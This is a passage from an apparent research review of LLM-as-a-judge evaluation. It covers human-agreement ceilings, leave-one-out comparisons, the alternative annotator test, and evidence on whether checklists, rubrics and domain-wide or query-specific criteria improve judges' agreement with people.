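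| 95 to 5 on 47% of pairs, 65 to 35 on the rest | 57% | 85% | 43% | 29% | 29% |
| Everyone agrees on 43% of pairs, the rest are coin flips | 57% | 71% | 46% | 18% | 36% |

The ceiling is high if most disagreements come from a lone dissenter and low if many pairs split three to two. In most cases, five votes per pair don't determine the ceiling exactly, but they narrow the range a good deal. With results like those in the middle row, the ceiling would have to lie between about 78% and 87%. Researchers don't need five votes on every pair, because two extra votes on each of 200 pairs (400 votes in all) would usually be enough to tell these three populations apart.

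Larger panels also raise the highest accuracy a judge can reach, because their majorities are less noisy. If people split 83 to 17 on every pair, an ideal judge matches a three-vote majority 92% of the time and a five-vote majority 96% of the time. If people split evenly, the judge's accuracy stays at 50% however many of them vote.

A judge's results can provide further evidence about the ceiling, even with only three votes per pair. Suppose annotators were either certain to agree on a pair or equally likely to choose either response. Every 2–1 split would then come from the second kind of pair, and a judge could match the majority on those splits more than half the time only by luck. If a judge does clearly better than half on them, the ceiling is above pairwise agreement.

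Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, provide such a result for a different kind of task, yes-or-no classification. The three of them and 13 LLMs each labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same instructions. The researchers then held out one human coder at a time and checked how often the LLMs matched that person. When the other two coders agreed, the LLMs matched the held-out coder about 89% of the time on the seven tasks with higher human reliability and 81% on the other seven. When the other two disagreed, the figures fell to 66% and 65%.

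In the second situation, the held-out coder's label breaks the tie, so it is also the majority label of the three. The LLMs therefore matched the majority about 65% of the time on the texts that divided people, so the majority label must have been predictable for at least some of them. This may be partly because one coder was consistently stricter or more lenient than the other two, which would make the majority easier to predict. Classifying texts is also a different task from choosing between answers. Still, for these tasks, pairwise agreement looks too low to be the ceiling on a judge's accuracy.

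Clearer instructions can also raise the ceiling on a judge's accuracy. In one task, coders decided whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for this task with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Chance-corrected agreement among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent LLMs also agreed with the coders more. Much of the original disagreement had come from the wording of the rules, which a researcher can fix before paying for more votes.

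### Judges that beat pairwise human agreement

A judge can match the majority more often than two annotators agree with each other, so pairwise agreement is not an upper bound on its accuracy. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) generated arguments for a ban on single-use plastics and asked 288 people recruited online to choose the better argument in 10 pairs each. The pool had only 50 pairs, so each received about 58 votes. Two participants agreed 56.0% of the time, barely more than chance, but GPT-5-mini matched the majority on 72.0% of the pairs, 16 points higher.

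With only 50 pairs, the margin of error on the judge's accuracy is about 12 points, but even the lower end, 60%, is above the 56% pairwise agreement between people. This is not surprising given the size of the panel. Suppose people split 67 to 33 on every pair, which also produces 56% pairwise agreement. Two people drawn at random will often disagree, but a vote of 58 people will almost always go to the more popular argument, so an ideal judge would score close to 100%.

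A judge can match the annotators' majority rating more often than two annotators match each other. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) had four annotators rate 168 generated images from 0 to 2 for how well each depicted a described subject. Two annotators gave the same rating 57.6% of the time, while the judge, a small open-weight vision model called Qwen3-VL-8B, matched the majority rating 67.9% of the time. The judge's weighted kappa against the majority, which counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.729, higher than the kappa between any two annotators.

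The same ratings from the judge had kappas between 0.532 and 0.581 when compared with each annotator's separately. The average kappa between two humans was 0.531, so most of the judge's apparent superiority disappeared when the target was a single person.

### Comparing a judge and a person fairly

It is therefore unfair to compare a judge's agreement with a majority to one person's agreement with another, because the majority is easier for anyone to match. If people divide 83 to 17 on every pair, a typical annotator matches one other annotator 71.4% of the time but the majority of three others 77.5% of the time. In the study by Granqvist and colleagues, the judge agreed with the majority of the five experts more than the experts agreed with one another, but the researchers warn that this comparison "is not symmetric", because a majority vote reduces the noise from individual annotators.

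The opposite mistake is to compare each annotator with a majority that includes their own vote. In the deep-research study, the average expert would match the three-vote majority 86% of the time on this measure, partly because each expert helped decide it.

A fair comparison leaves out one annotator at a time and measures how often the judge and that annotator each match the majority of the others. Xu and colleagues do something close to this, using average ratings instead of majorities. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.698 with the average of all four annotators, while each annotator's correlation with the average of the other three was between 0.587 and 0.657. The judge still does better, but by much less than the comparison of 67.9% with 57.6% suggests, and it has a slight advantage because its target averages four people rather than three.

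For the plastics arguments, where pairwise agreement was 56.0%, the formulas give a fair human figure of roughly 56% to 67%, depending on how much the pairs vary. This is how often an individual participant would match the majority of all the others. GPT-5-mini's 72.0% is above that range, but with 50 pairs the difference between 72% and 67% could easily be luck.

With only three annotators, leaving one out can result in no majority, because the other two may disagree. If such a split earns half a point, the average annotator's score equals the pairwise agreement, and a judge's score computed the same way equals its average agreement with individual annotators. In the deep-research study, the experts' 71.4% should therefore be compared with the rubric generator's agreement with single experts, rather than with its 65.68%. That agreement would be about 61% if its rubrics were equally accurate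 on pairs where the experts were unanimous and pairs where they split, and about 66% if the rubrics were at chance on the split pairs. Either way, the generator agreed with an expert somewhat less often than another expert would have. The 71.4% is a useful benchmark for a judge meant to stand in for one more expert, but a judge could score higher.

Even when scored against one annotator, an ideal judge can exceed the rate at which two annotators agree, because (1 + d)/2 is at least as large as (1 + d²)/2. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with humans 85% of the time, compared with 81% between humans. With 81% agreement between annotators, the highest accuracy a judge could reach against a single annotator is between 81% and 89%, so a judge that usually picked the more popular answer could have scored 85%.

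### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the leave-one-out comparison into a test with a yes-or-no result. It asks whether researchers can justify using the judge in place of another human annotator, and it needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 labelled items. For labels such as "first answer" and "second answer", it works like this:

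1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label as the judge, and the share who chose the same label as the person left out.
2. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the person's. This is the judge's advantage probability. Then count how often the person's share is at least as high as the judge's. A tie counts for both.
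3. Test whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the person's figure minus a margin, ε. The margin reflects the lower cost of the judge. The suggested values are 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for the number of tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

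The average of the advantage probabilities also serves as a score for comparing judges. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge on this score is one that always gives the majority vote, and that it scores exactly 1. The reason is simple for categorical labels. An annotator who voted with the majority chose the same label as this judge, so they tie. An annotator who voted against the majority has fewer of the remaining annotators on their side than the judge has. The judge never comes out behind, however much the annotators disagree. (For numerical ratings scored by squared error, the best judge gives the annotators' average.)

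This theorem is consistent with the ceiling derived above because the theorem's ideal judge knows how the annotators in the study voted. A real judge can at best know which answer is more popular, and sometimes all three annotators will vote for the other one. At 71.4% pairwise agreement, a judge that always chose the more popular answer would have an advantage probability between 0.93 and just under 1.

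With three annotators and two possible answers, the test checks whether the judge agrees with individual annotators almost as often as they agree with one another, within a margin of ε. This is because, averaged over the annotators, the human advantage probability minus the judge's equals pairwise human agreement minus the judge's agreement with a single annotator. The deep-research rubric generator falls short of human agreement by roughly 6 to 10 points, so it would probably pass with the expert margin of 20 points.

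That margin is generous. A judge that flips a coin agrees with any annotator half the time. If the three experts agree with one another less than 70% of the time, this judge is within 20 points of them and would pass on a large enough sample. With a margin of 0.1, it would pass only if they agreed less than 60% of the time. Calderon and colleagues advise a margin no larger than 0.1 when human agreement is low, and they ask researchers to report that agreement beside the result. Readers need both the margin and the level of human agreement to interpret a pass.

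The advantage probability needs similar care, because ties inflate it. Bamberger and colleagues report 0.841 for GPT-5-mini on the plastics arguments, but a participant drawn at random would have scored about 0.78 against another participant. Together with GPT-5-mini's 72.0% accuracy, the 0.841 implies that people were split about 57 to 43 on the pairs where the model went against the majority, so its errors were mostly on arguments that people found nearly equal.

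Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets, from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions, with six older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one model passed with at least one way of prompting it. With a plain prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench or SummEval, a set of ratings of summaries. Adding four worked examples to the prompt improved nearly all the judges and let some pass on SummEval. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the results worse in 45% of cases.

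Two of the datasets show how misleading the unfair comparison can be. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the majority more often (68%) than two humans agreed with each other (66%), but it won against none of the three annotators and failed. On LGBTeen, where experts assessed the emotional support that LLMs offered to queer teenagers, GPT-4o matched the majority less often (63%) than two humans agreed with each other (69%), but it won against three of the four annotators and passed.

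GPT-4o may have failed the test on MT-Bench only because the study was too small, so the failure is not strong evidence against it. Its average advantage probability was 0.77 on both datasets, but each MT-Bench annotator had labelled only about 82 items, compared with 640 in LGBTeen, which made a real advantage harder to detect. Most MT-Bench items also had just two votes, so once one annotator was left out, the target was a single person's vote.

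The test adds less when the goal is to choose between judges. On the datasets with categorical labels, ranking the models by accuracy against the majority gave almost the same order as ranking them by advantage probability, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.92. Someone comparing a checklist with a domain rubric on the same pairs can therefore use plain accuracy, since annotator disagreement limits both to the same maximum. The leave-one-out comparison is needed to tell whether either of them is as good as a person.

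### Human-level agreement can hide a bias

In a second round, the image study had the problem that Arawjo simulated, in which a judge agrees well with people but still favors one side of a comparison. Xu and colleagues tested whether giving an image generator a short, correct description of the subject works better than letting it write out its own reasoning before it draws. The judge scored images made with the description 0.38 points higher on the scale from 0 to 2. Two annotators then rated images for 40 new prompts and found a difference of 0.03, with a standard error of 0.11.

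This had not shown up in the first round. The judge agreed with the four annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, and a test for bias toward any particular way of writing the text found none. But that test had only 21 images for each way and could not have detected a bias smaller than about 0.45 points. The second round could detect a smaller bias because people rated images made from the same prompts in both ways. The researchers dropped the claim that the description was better and reported that the two were equally good.

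## Does a judge given criteria agree with people more than one asked outright?

Giving a judge criteria sometimes raises its agreement with people and sometimes lowers it. Checklists help small models a great deal. Stronger judges gain less, and mostly when they use the criteria alongside an overall comparison. In a test on legal work, lawyers and LLM judges both did worse when they scored answers with expert rubrics than when they compared the answers directly.

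### Making and using a checklist

In *RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes a checklist for each query, using both the query and a reference answer. It is instructed to put the necessary keywords, formats and values into the questions. Suppose a user asks for the date of the 15th day after Christmas 2024, formatted as JSON. The checklist asks whether the answer is valid JSON and whether it includes "Jan 9 2025". A small judge then only has to look for the date, without working it out. But if GPT-4o gets the date wrong, every judge that uses the checklist will mark correct answers down.

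Furuhashi and colleagues compared six ways of generating checklists, all with GPT-4o:

- a basic prompt, which produced between four and five items per query on average
- the same prompt with an instruction to consider what the right answer might be, which produced items such as whether the response simplified a derivative to 4x + 5
- a version with half as many items
- a version with half as many again
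- a version in which the model rated its own checklist and then rewrote it
- a prompt from an earlier method, Ticking, which usually gives two to eight items

Furuhashi and colleagues had the judge answer all the items in one call. Wei and colleagues used a separate call for each item, and they tested whether a judge's earlier verdicts influence its later ones. They filled in the earlier verdicts on a checklist with all "yes" or all "no" and checked whether the next verdict changed. It changed more often for items further down the list, and smaller models tended to be more affected. Separate calls take less computation than they might seem to, because the query and the answer are the same each time and the computer can reuse its work on them.

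Instead of counting the items marked "yes", Wei and colleagues use the judge's probabilities. For each item they compute

P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

and average the results over the checklist. If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the item scores 0.75, so a hesitant yes counts for less than a firm one. This matters for small models, which often contradict themselves. When Qwen2-1.5B answered the same checklist questions three times, its answers were inconsistent on more than half of them.

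### Early results: rankings and small judges

In 2024, Lin and colleagues tested the effect of checklists by removing them from the judge's prompt. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, scored answers from a range of models, and the researchers compared the models' average scores with their ratings on Chatbot Arena. The correlation was 0.925 with the checklists and 0.905 without them, a small difference for a comparison of what seems to be only 14 models. The paper's main results give 0.940 for what looks like the same measure as the 0.925, a discrepancy almost as large as the checklists' apparent effect. The test covered only the ranking of models.

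Wei and colleagues did test individual pairs. They asked 13 small models to score answers from MT-Bench and checked whether the higher score went to the answer that human annotators preferred, with ties included. The table shows five of the 13. For the first results column, the judge wrote an analysis and gave a score out of 10. For the second, it assessed every answer with the same six questions, on qualities such as relevance and depth.

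| Judge | Analysis and score | Six fixed questions | Query-specific checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 57.8% | 53.1% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.6% | 46.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 37.9% | 43.9% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.1% | 46.5% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.6% | 36.5% | 33.6% |

Two humans agreed with each other 64.7% of the time, and GPT-4o without a checklist agreed with the humans 66.6% of the time. The query-specific checklist helped all 13 models, though Llama-3.2-1B gained only a point.

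Some of these gains probably come from breaking ties. About a quarter of the human labels on MT-Bench are ties, so a judge that gave every answer the same score would agree with people about a quarter of the time. The weakest models did about that well when asked for a score outright. Averaged probabilities are rarely equal, so using them would help these models even if the questions were poor. Consistent with this, the six fixed questions raised agreement for all six models with fewer than 3 billion parameters but lowered it for six of the seven larger ones. The query-specific checklist beat the fixed questions for 12 of the 13 models, which is better evidence that the content of the questions matters.

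Much of that content came from GPT-4o, so the comparison is partly between a small model working alone and a small model helped by a large one. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced the judge's own analysis with one by GPT-4o and measured its agreement with two other judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the small model Qwen2-7B, agreement rose from 45% to 77% with GPT-4o and from 45% to 60% with Claude. For the larger Qwen2-72B, it rose from 61% to 74% with GPT-4o, but only from 62% to 63% with Claude. GPT-4o's analysis seems to have made the small model a better judge and the large one mainly more like GPT-4o. No people took part in this experiment, but it is a reason not to assume that a strong judge would benefit from another model's checklist. The main test didn't address this, as it gave no checklists to models with 70 billion parameters or more.

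### Checklists for every pair, or only for uncertain ones

Furuhashi and colleagues tested whether a judge needs a checklist every time. They used eight judges, from 7-billion-parameter models up to GPT-4o, and 885 pairs from LLMBar and related sets. Each judge first compared every pair ten times without a checklist, five times in each order. A split among the ten verdicts, such as seven to three, presumably meant that the judge's choice was uncertain and that a checklist might help. The researchers tried five thresholds for how many dissenting verdicts should trigger the checklist, as well as using it on every pair and on none.

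Six of the eight judges were less accurate with no checklist than with any of the six kinds of checklist, although the smaller models among them improved only slightly. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, was least accurate with the checklists it had rated and rewritten itself.

Using the checklist only on uncertain pairs often did better than either extreme. With six kinds of checklist and eight judges there were 48 combinations, and selective use brought a statistically significant improvement in 20 of them. These were very unevenly distributed:

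| Judge | Kinds of checklist with a significant gain from selective use |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 of 6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 of 6 |
| Four other judges | 0 of 6 each |

The smaller Gemma model improved with every kind of checklist and the 27-billion-parameter version with none, so a larger judge doesn't necessarily benefit more. No kind of checklist was best for all the judges. The paper reports the thresholds on the same pairs, without a separate test set, so the best threshold may do worse on new data.

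The results were weaker when the judge rated a single answer from 1 to 5. Here the researchers used 250 answers from another benchmark, InFoBench, each rated by three experts, and applied a checklist when the judge's repeated ratings varied. None of the 48 combinations showed a significant improvement. This may say as much about the data as about checklists. There were fewer than a third as many items, and the experts' own ratings correlated at only 0.35 on the easier questions and 0.52 on the harder ones. On LLMBar, human annotators agree more than 90% of the time. (Its clear-cut pairs don't show how well a checklist helps a judge predict a divided vote.)

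To find out which items did harm, the researchers removed them one at a time and had the smallest judge, Qwen2.5-7B, re-evaluate the answers. In checklists that had made this judge less accurate, removing an item improved the match with human labels about 40% of the time, usually by very little. The researchers read the most harmful items and found more than 85% of them reasonable. Most of these reasonable items also resembled criteria that people had written. Someone reading a checklist would therefore have trouble telling which items to delete.

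### Adding a rubric to a direct verdict

A developer can also keep the direct judge and combine its verdict with a rubric score. *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tried this on research questions in eight fields. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the questions and about eight criteria for each, drawing some criteria from published survey articles, which summarize the research on a topic, and others from its own knowledge. The survey articles were a useful check. When the model wrote rubrics from its own knowledge alone, experts flagged 11% of the items as empty, unclear or wrong, and some of those items required papers that don't exist.

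The judge compares two answers directly, once in each order. It also rates how well each answer covers each criterion, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (completely). An answer's total is

4 × (number of direct comparisons won) + (sum of the coverage ratings)

and the answer with the higher total wins. With eight criteria, coverage can contribute up to 32 points and the direct verdict only 8, so the rubric might seem to dominate. But only the difference between the two answers matters. If the direct judge prefers answer A in both orders, A starts 8 points ahead, and B can win only by leading on coverage by more than 8, or more than a full point per criterion. If the direct judge changes its mind when the order is swapped, each answer gets 4 points and the rubric alone decides. The formula therefore does something close to what Furuhashi and colleagues did on purpose. It usually keeps the direct verdict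 when the judge is consistent and relies on the criteria when it isn't.

The researchers compared these verdicts with the preferences of 31 experts, mostly PhD students, who judged answers by GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, agreement with the experts' most common choice rose from about 71% to 74%. The other two judges, Claude 4 Sonnet and the open-weight Prometheus 2, also improved, and the rubrics helped in seven of the eight fields. It takes hundreds of pairs to establish a gain of about 3 points, so the consistency across judges and fields is more convincing than the figure for any one judge. The study compares the direct judge only with the combination, so it doesn't show how well the rubric works alone.

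Yifei and colleagues say the gap between the judge and human agreement narrowed from 12.7 points to 9.6, a reduction of 24%. This depends on their upper bound of 84% for agreement between humans, and they don't explain in the main text how they calculated it. If 84% is how often two experts agreed with each other, the upper bound for agreement with a majority of three could be as high as 98%. With that bound, the gap would have narrowed from about 27 points to 23, a reduction of only 12%. If 84% is instead how often an expert agreed with a three-vote majority that included their own vote, two experts agreed only about 68% of the time, and the judge had already passed that level before it used a rubric. The 3-point gain is the same in either case, so it is the safer figure to quote.

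### A company's test of four methods

The largest gain comes from an internal evaluation at the Russian company T-Tech. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, built a model for more than 200 internal applications and needed a judge to compare it with other models. They first used one direct judge for every kind of task, and its verdicts agreed with expert annotators' with a kappa of 0.62.

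For open-ended tasks, they had a model called Kimi-K2.5 write a checklist for each request. It separated objective criteria, based on the fixed part of a request that an application sends again and again, from subjective criteria, based on the part that changes each time. They then tested four ways of using the checklists, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

| Method | Kappa on summarization | Kappa on content generation |
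|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison without criteria | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Criteria in the prompt as guidance, one overall verdict | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Verdict on each criterion, then a fixed rule picks the winner | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Verdict on each criterion, then an overall verdict from the judge | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Guidance helped a little on both tasks. Grading each criterion separately helped a lot on content generation but hurt on summarization. On both tasks, the judge did better when it gave an overall verdict after grading the criteria than when a rule picked the winner from its grades.

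Under that rule, an answer that fails any objective criterion loses outright, and the subjective criteria count only if neither answer has been eliminated. A judge that makes occasional mistakes will therefore reject many good answers. If it wrongly marks a criterion as failed 5% of the time and a checklist has six objective criteria, more than a quarter of perfect answers would fail at least one.

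On summarization, the judge's mistakes in grading the criteria seem to have been the main problem. Three annotators had graded each criterion and also given an overall preference. When Tsymboi and colleagues applied the same rule to the annotators' grades, the result matched the annotators' overall preference with a kappa of 0.85, compared with 0.53 for the judge's grades. The criteria must therefore have covered most of what the annotators cared about. The subjective criteria mattered too, since with only the objective ones, the kappa for the annotators' grades fell from 0.85 to 0.72 on summarization and from 0.87 to 0.49 on content generation.

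The annotators went through the checklist themselves, which may have shaped their overall preferences. If the researchers tested the judge against those same preferences, as seems likely, the checklist gave it an advantage that it would not have against people who simply read two answers and chose one. The researchers also used the results in the table to pick the best method for each task, so the final kappas are probably somewhat optimistic. These problems can't easily explain a rise as large as 0.49 to 0.79, but a fairer test might find a smaller gain.

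For classification and information extraction, the company checked each answer against a human-verified reference answer instead of comparing two answers. This makes sense because these tasks have a right answer.

### Lawyers who scored and compared the same kind of work

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against rubrics. It had 51 practicing lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, score some answers with rubrics and compare others directly. The 30 tasks included revising an indemnification clause in a client's favor and preparing questions for jurors. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task, with points for good elements and deductions for faults such as invented facts.

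For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three intended levels of quality. The prompt asked for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. Each lawyer saw one answer from each level, and alternated from task to task between scoring all three with the rubric and comparing them two at a time. The study collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

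The researchers then checked how well each method put the three levels in the intended order:

| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in which the higher level won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers on each task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The difference between the methods looks much larger in the rank correlation than in the share of pairs, because the rank correlation pools the lawyers' judgments first. There were about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer picks the higher level 67% of the time, a majority of 17 will pick it about 93% of the time.

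Pooling the lawyers' scores improved the rubrics' results very little. The 54.2% success rate without pooling corresponds to a rank correlation of roughly 0.1, and pooling raised the correlation only to 0.150. Pooling should have largely canceled out random scoring errors, so the rubrics themselves must often have failed to reward the qualities that separated the three levels, and more lawyers wouldn't have fixed that. Answers from different levels received the same score on about three quarters of the criteria. In a rubric with 12 criteria, only about three would then separate two answers, and a mistake on one or two of those could change the winner.

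### What the constructed quality levels can show

The order of the three levels was fixed in advance, so it doesn't appear to favor either comparisons or rubrics. Using the lawyers' preferences as the standard would have made comparisons win by definition, and using the rubric scores would have done the same for rubrics.

But the order is based only on the quality each prompt asked for, and an answer written to an "intermediate" standard can still turn out better than one written to an "excellent" standard. The researchers had an experienced lawyer review the approach. They also had GPT-5.4 compare answers from neighboring levels, and it picked the higher-level answer in 69 of 100 pairs at the top of the scale and 67 of 100 at the bottom. They kept the difference between levels fairly subtle so that the comparisons wouldn't be trivial. All six qualities also rose and fell together, and a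 general impression is probably enough to notice that kind of difference. A rubric might be more useful for real memos, where a judge may have to weigh one that is thorough but unclear against one that is clear but thin.

Length is a more serious problem. The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the pairs, so someone who always chose the longer answer would have picked it far more often than the lawyers did. To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent answers and generated new, longer versions of the weaker ones. Twelve lawyers returned and made 300 comparisons. They preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time when it was the shorter one, down from 70.3% originally.

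The researchers separate the effect of length, L, from the effect of everything else, Q, by assuming that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so about 66% of the original advantage over chance is associated with length. With length balanced, the lawyers would prefer the excellent answer 57.0% of the time. That is only about 3 points above the 54.2% for rubric scores, but the two figures come from different sets of pairs, and the follow-up didn't repeat the rubric scoring. The 95% interval for Q is also wide, from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

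This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, since a longer legal analysis may be more useful because it covers more exceptions, and the rewritten answers may have improved as they grew. The size of the length gap also had no clear effect on the original preferences. Still, the experiment can't separate recognizing quality from preferring longer documents, so the contrast between 0.908 and 0.150 shouldn't be read as the general advantage of comparison over rubrics.

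### Did LLM judges follow the lawyers?

GPT-5.4 evaluated the same tasks by both methods and picked the higher-level answer about 17 percentage points more often when comparing answers than when scoring them with a rubric. For the lawyers, the difference was about 13 points. All eight LLM judges in a wider test, which covered several providers and model sizes, also did better with comparisons. LLM judges again did better with comparisons when the researchers varied the six qualities separately in a further experiment, but people did not evaluate those answers.

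Part of GPT-5.4's trouble with the rubrics came from the deductions. The points it gave for good elements rose with the intended level of quality, but its deductions for faults canceled out the increase. When the researchers ignored the deductions, its rubric scores matched the intended order much more closely. The same change made little difference to the lawyers' scores. A developer whose rubric fails with an LLM judge should therefore check the positive and negative points separately before giving up on the criteria.

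*JudgmentBench* uses the intended level as its standard instead of a majority label, so it doesn't directly measure judge accuracy as other studies do. It does compare GPT-5.4's ranking of the answers with the ranking lawyers produced by the same method. The average rank correlation was 0.375 when both compared answers and 0.200 when both used rubrics. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 0.611 and 0.242. Both models were closer to the lawyers when comparing answers, but GPT-5.4 wasn't very close with either method.

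### Guidance, replacement or second opinion

Criteria are least risky when they guide a judge that still compares the answers as a whole. This approach brought modest gains on both of T-Tech's tasks and for most of the judges that Furuhashi and colleagues tested. The judge can consider points it would have missed and can still respond to differences that no criterion mentions. However, it gives no stated weights to inspect.

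Criteria have to be much better when a total score replaces the comparison. They have to cover what people care about, distinguish between two good answers, and be simple enough for the judge to apply with few mistakes. T-Tech's content-generation checklists seem to have come close to meeting these requirements. The legal rubrics did not, even when lawyers applied them. Still, a total score works when there is only one answer to grade, and scoring each criterion shows which requirements the answer missed. Scoring also takes fewer judgments when there are many systems to test, because ten systems need ten scores per query but 45 pairwise comparisons. A team that needs these advantages can use a rubric if it first checks the totals against people's preferences.

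The third option is to ask for criteria only when the direct judge is unsure. A developer can run the judge once in each order and use a checklist on the pairs where the verdict changes, which takes far fewer calls than the ten runs in the checklist study. Norman and colleagues measured how often this happens on MT-Bench. At those rates, a checklist that always settled these pairs correctly would add about 9.5 points to the accuracy of Qwen 3 8B but only about 2 to that of Claude Opus 4.6, assuming each pair would otherwise count as a tie worth half a point. Most of a strong judge's errors are on pairs where it gives the same wrong verdict in both orders, so the checklist would not be used on them.

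## Do criteria shared by a whole domain work better than criteria written for each query?

When queries vary widely, criteria written for each query seem to match human preferences better than shared criteria do. In the main test with human votes, on writing tasks, a fixed rubric for each domain did worst. A shared rubric is more likely to work in a narrow field, if experts wrote it and the judge is strong enough to apply it, but researchers have tested that case much less.

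### The case for shared criteria

Experts write a domain rubric only once, so it costs the same whether the judge grades 100 queries or a million. A team can pay a pharmacist to write one good rubric even if it could never pay for criteria for every question.

A fixed rubric is also easier to audit. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tests each criterion in a reusable rubric with 500 model-written answers that aim for a high score while violating the criterion's intent. A rubric with 20 criteria needs 10,000 of these answers, and a company can run the test once. Testing five new criteria for each of 1,000 queries would take 2.5 million answers.

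Shared criteria also make scores comparable across queries. If the share of a medical assistant's answers that warn of drug interactions rises from 70% to 80%, its developers know what changed. A rise in the average checklist score from 0.7 to 0.8 is harder to interpret, because every query has its own items and some checklists are easier to satisfy than others. Comparable scores help developers set a pass mark or track a system over time, but they don't help a judge pick the better of two answers to one query, since the judge applies the same checklist to both.

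Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in a shared rubric affects everything that depends on it. For example, a rubric that rewards too much caution will favor the same systems on every query. Mistakes in checklists written for each query are more likely to vary and partly cancel out when systems are ranked, although using a single prompt to generate the checklists can give them all the same bias.

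### The case for criteria written for each query

*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei et al., 2025) gives three reasons why fixed criteria fall short: they miss the particular features of specialized writing, they can't include a request's specific requirements for style, format or length, and they can't check whether the answer properly used the material the user supplied. For example, a user might attach a financial report and ask for a 500-word summary of the third quarter. A fixed rubric could include "follows the user's instructions", but a single verdict would then have to cover whether the summary is the right length, covers the right quarter and gets every figure right.

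Broad criteria also produce more ties. Suppose a criterion such as "communicates clearly" gives both answers the same verdict on 90% of pairs and favors each answer on 5%. If the verdicts are independent and count equally, a rubric of five such criteria will tie on about 63% of pairs, and a rubric of 37 will tie on about 21%. A longer rubric can therefore look better just because it picks a winner more often.

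### The WritingBench test

*WritingBench* is a set of 1,239 writing tasks in six domains, such as education and advertising, and 100 subdomains. To compare criteria, Wu and colleagues took 300 tasks covering all 100 subdomains and collected two answers to each from different models. Five trained annotators with backgrounds in linguistics compared the two answers, with the option to call them equal.

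Two LLM judges then scored the same answers with three sets of criteria. Domain experts wrote one set for all the tasks and another with fixed criteria for each domain. For the third, a language model wrote five criteria per query, each with a description and a guide to scoring. The judge gave a score out of 10 on each criterion, with a justification, and the average was the answer's total. The results show how often each judge agreed with the annotators:

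| Criteria | Written by | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every query | Experts | 69% | 65% |
| Fixed for each domain | Experts | 40% | 59% |
| Written for each query | A language model | 79% | 87% |

Wu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do the scoring, using 50,000 examples from larger models. It agreed with the annotators 83% of the time when it used the query-specific criteria.

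The lead of the query-specific criteria is unlikely to be due to chance. Even the smallest gap, 10 points over the global criteria with ChatGPT, would be significant at the 5% level no matter how many pairs both sets got wrong. It is less certain that domain criteria are worse than global ones for Claude. That 6-point gap would be significant only if one set was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 84 of the 300 pairs.

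### Why did the domain criteria do worst?

Wu and colleagues attribute the domain criteria's weaker results to the tasks being very diverse and drawn from varied sources. This can explain why domain criteria did worse than query-specific ones, since a single domain contains many kinds of writing. It doesn't explain why they also did worse than global criteria, which are even less specific.

One possible reason is that a domain criterion can be wrong for some queries in the domain. For example, an advertising rubric might reward a call to action, which suits an advertisement but would push the judge toward the worse of two market-research summaries. A general criterion such as "Is the text clear?" is less informative but rarely favors the worse response.

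Ties may explain much of ChatGPT's 40%. If every pair had a winner and the judge always chose one, random guessing would score that low on 300 pairs only about once in 3,000 tries, so the criteria would have to be steering ChatGPT toward answers that people disliked. But if ChatGPT gave equal totals on 42% of the pairs and was right on 69% of the others, its agreement would be 40% with ties counted as errors and 61% with ties given half credit.

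Frequent ties are plausible because the scores were close together. Even with query-specific criteria, 14 of the 16 models that Wu and colleagues ranked averaged between 7.0 and 8.6 out of 10, and an average of five whole-number scores can only change in steps of 0.2. Human ties could also have lowered the 40% figure if the judge rarely matched them. The paper's main text doesn't report how often the judge or the humans called a tie, or how the researchers scored ties, so the 40% is weak evidence that domain criteria mislead a judge. Claude's 59% is probably a better guide to how well domain criteria work.

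### What the test leaves open

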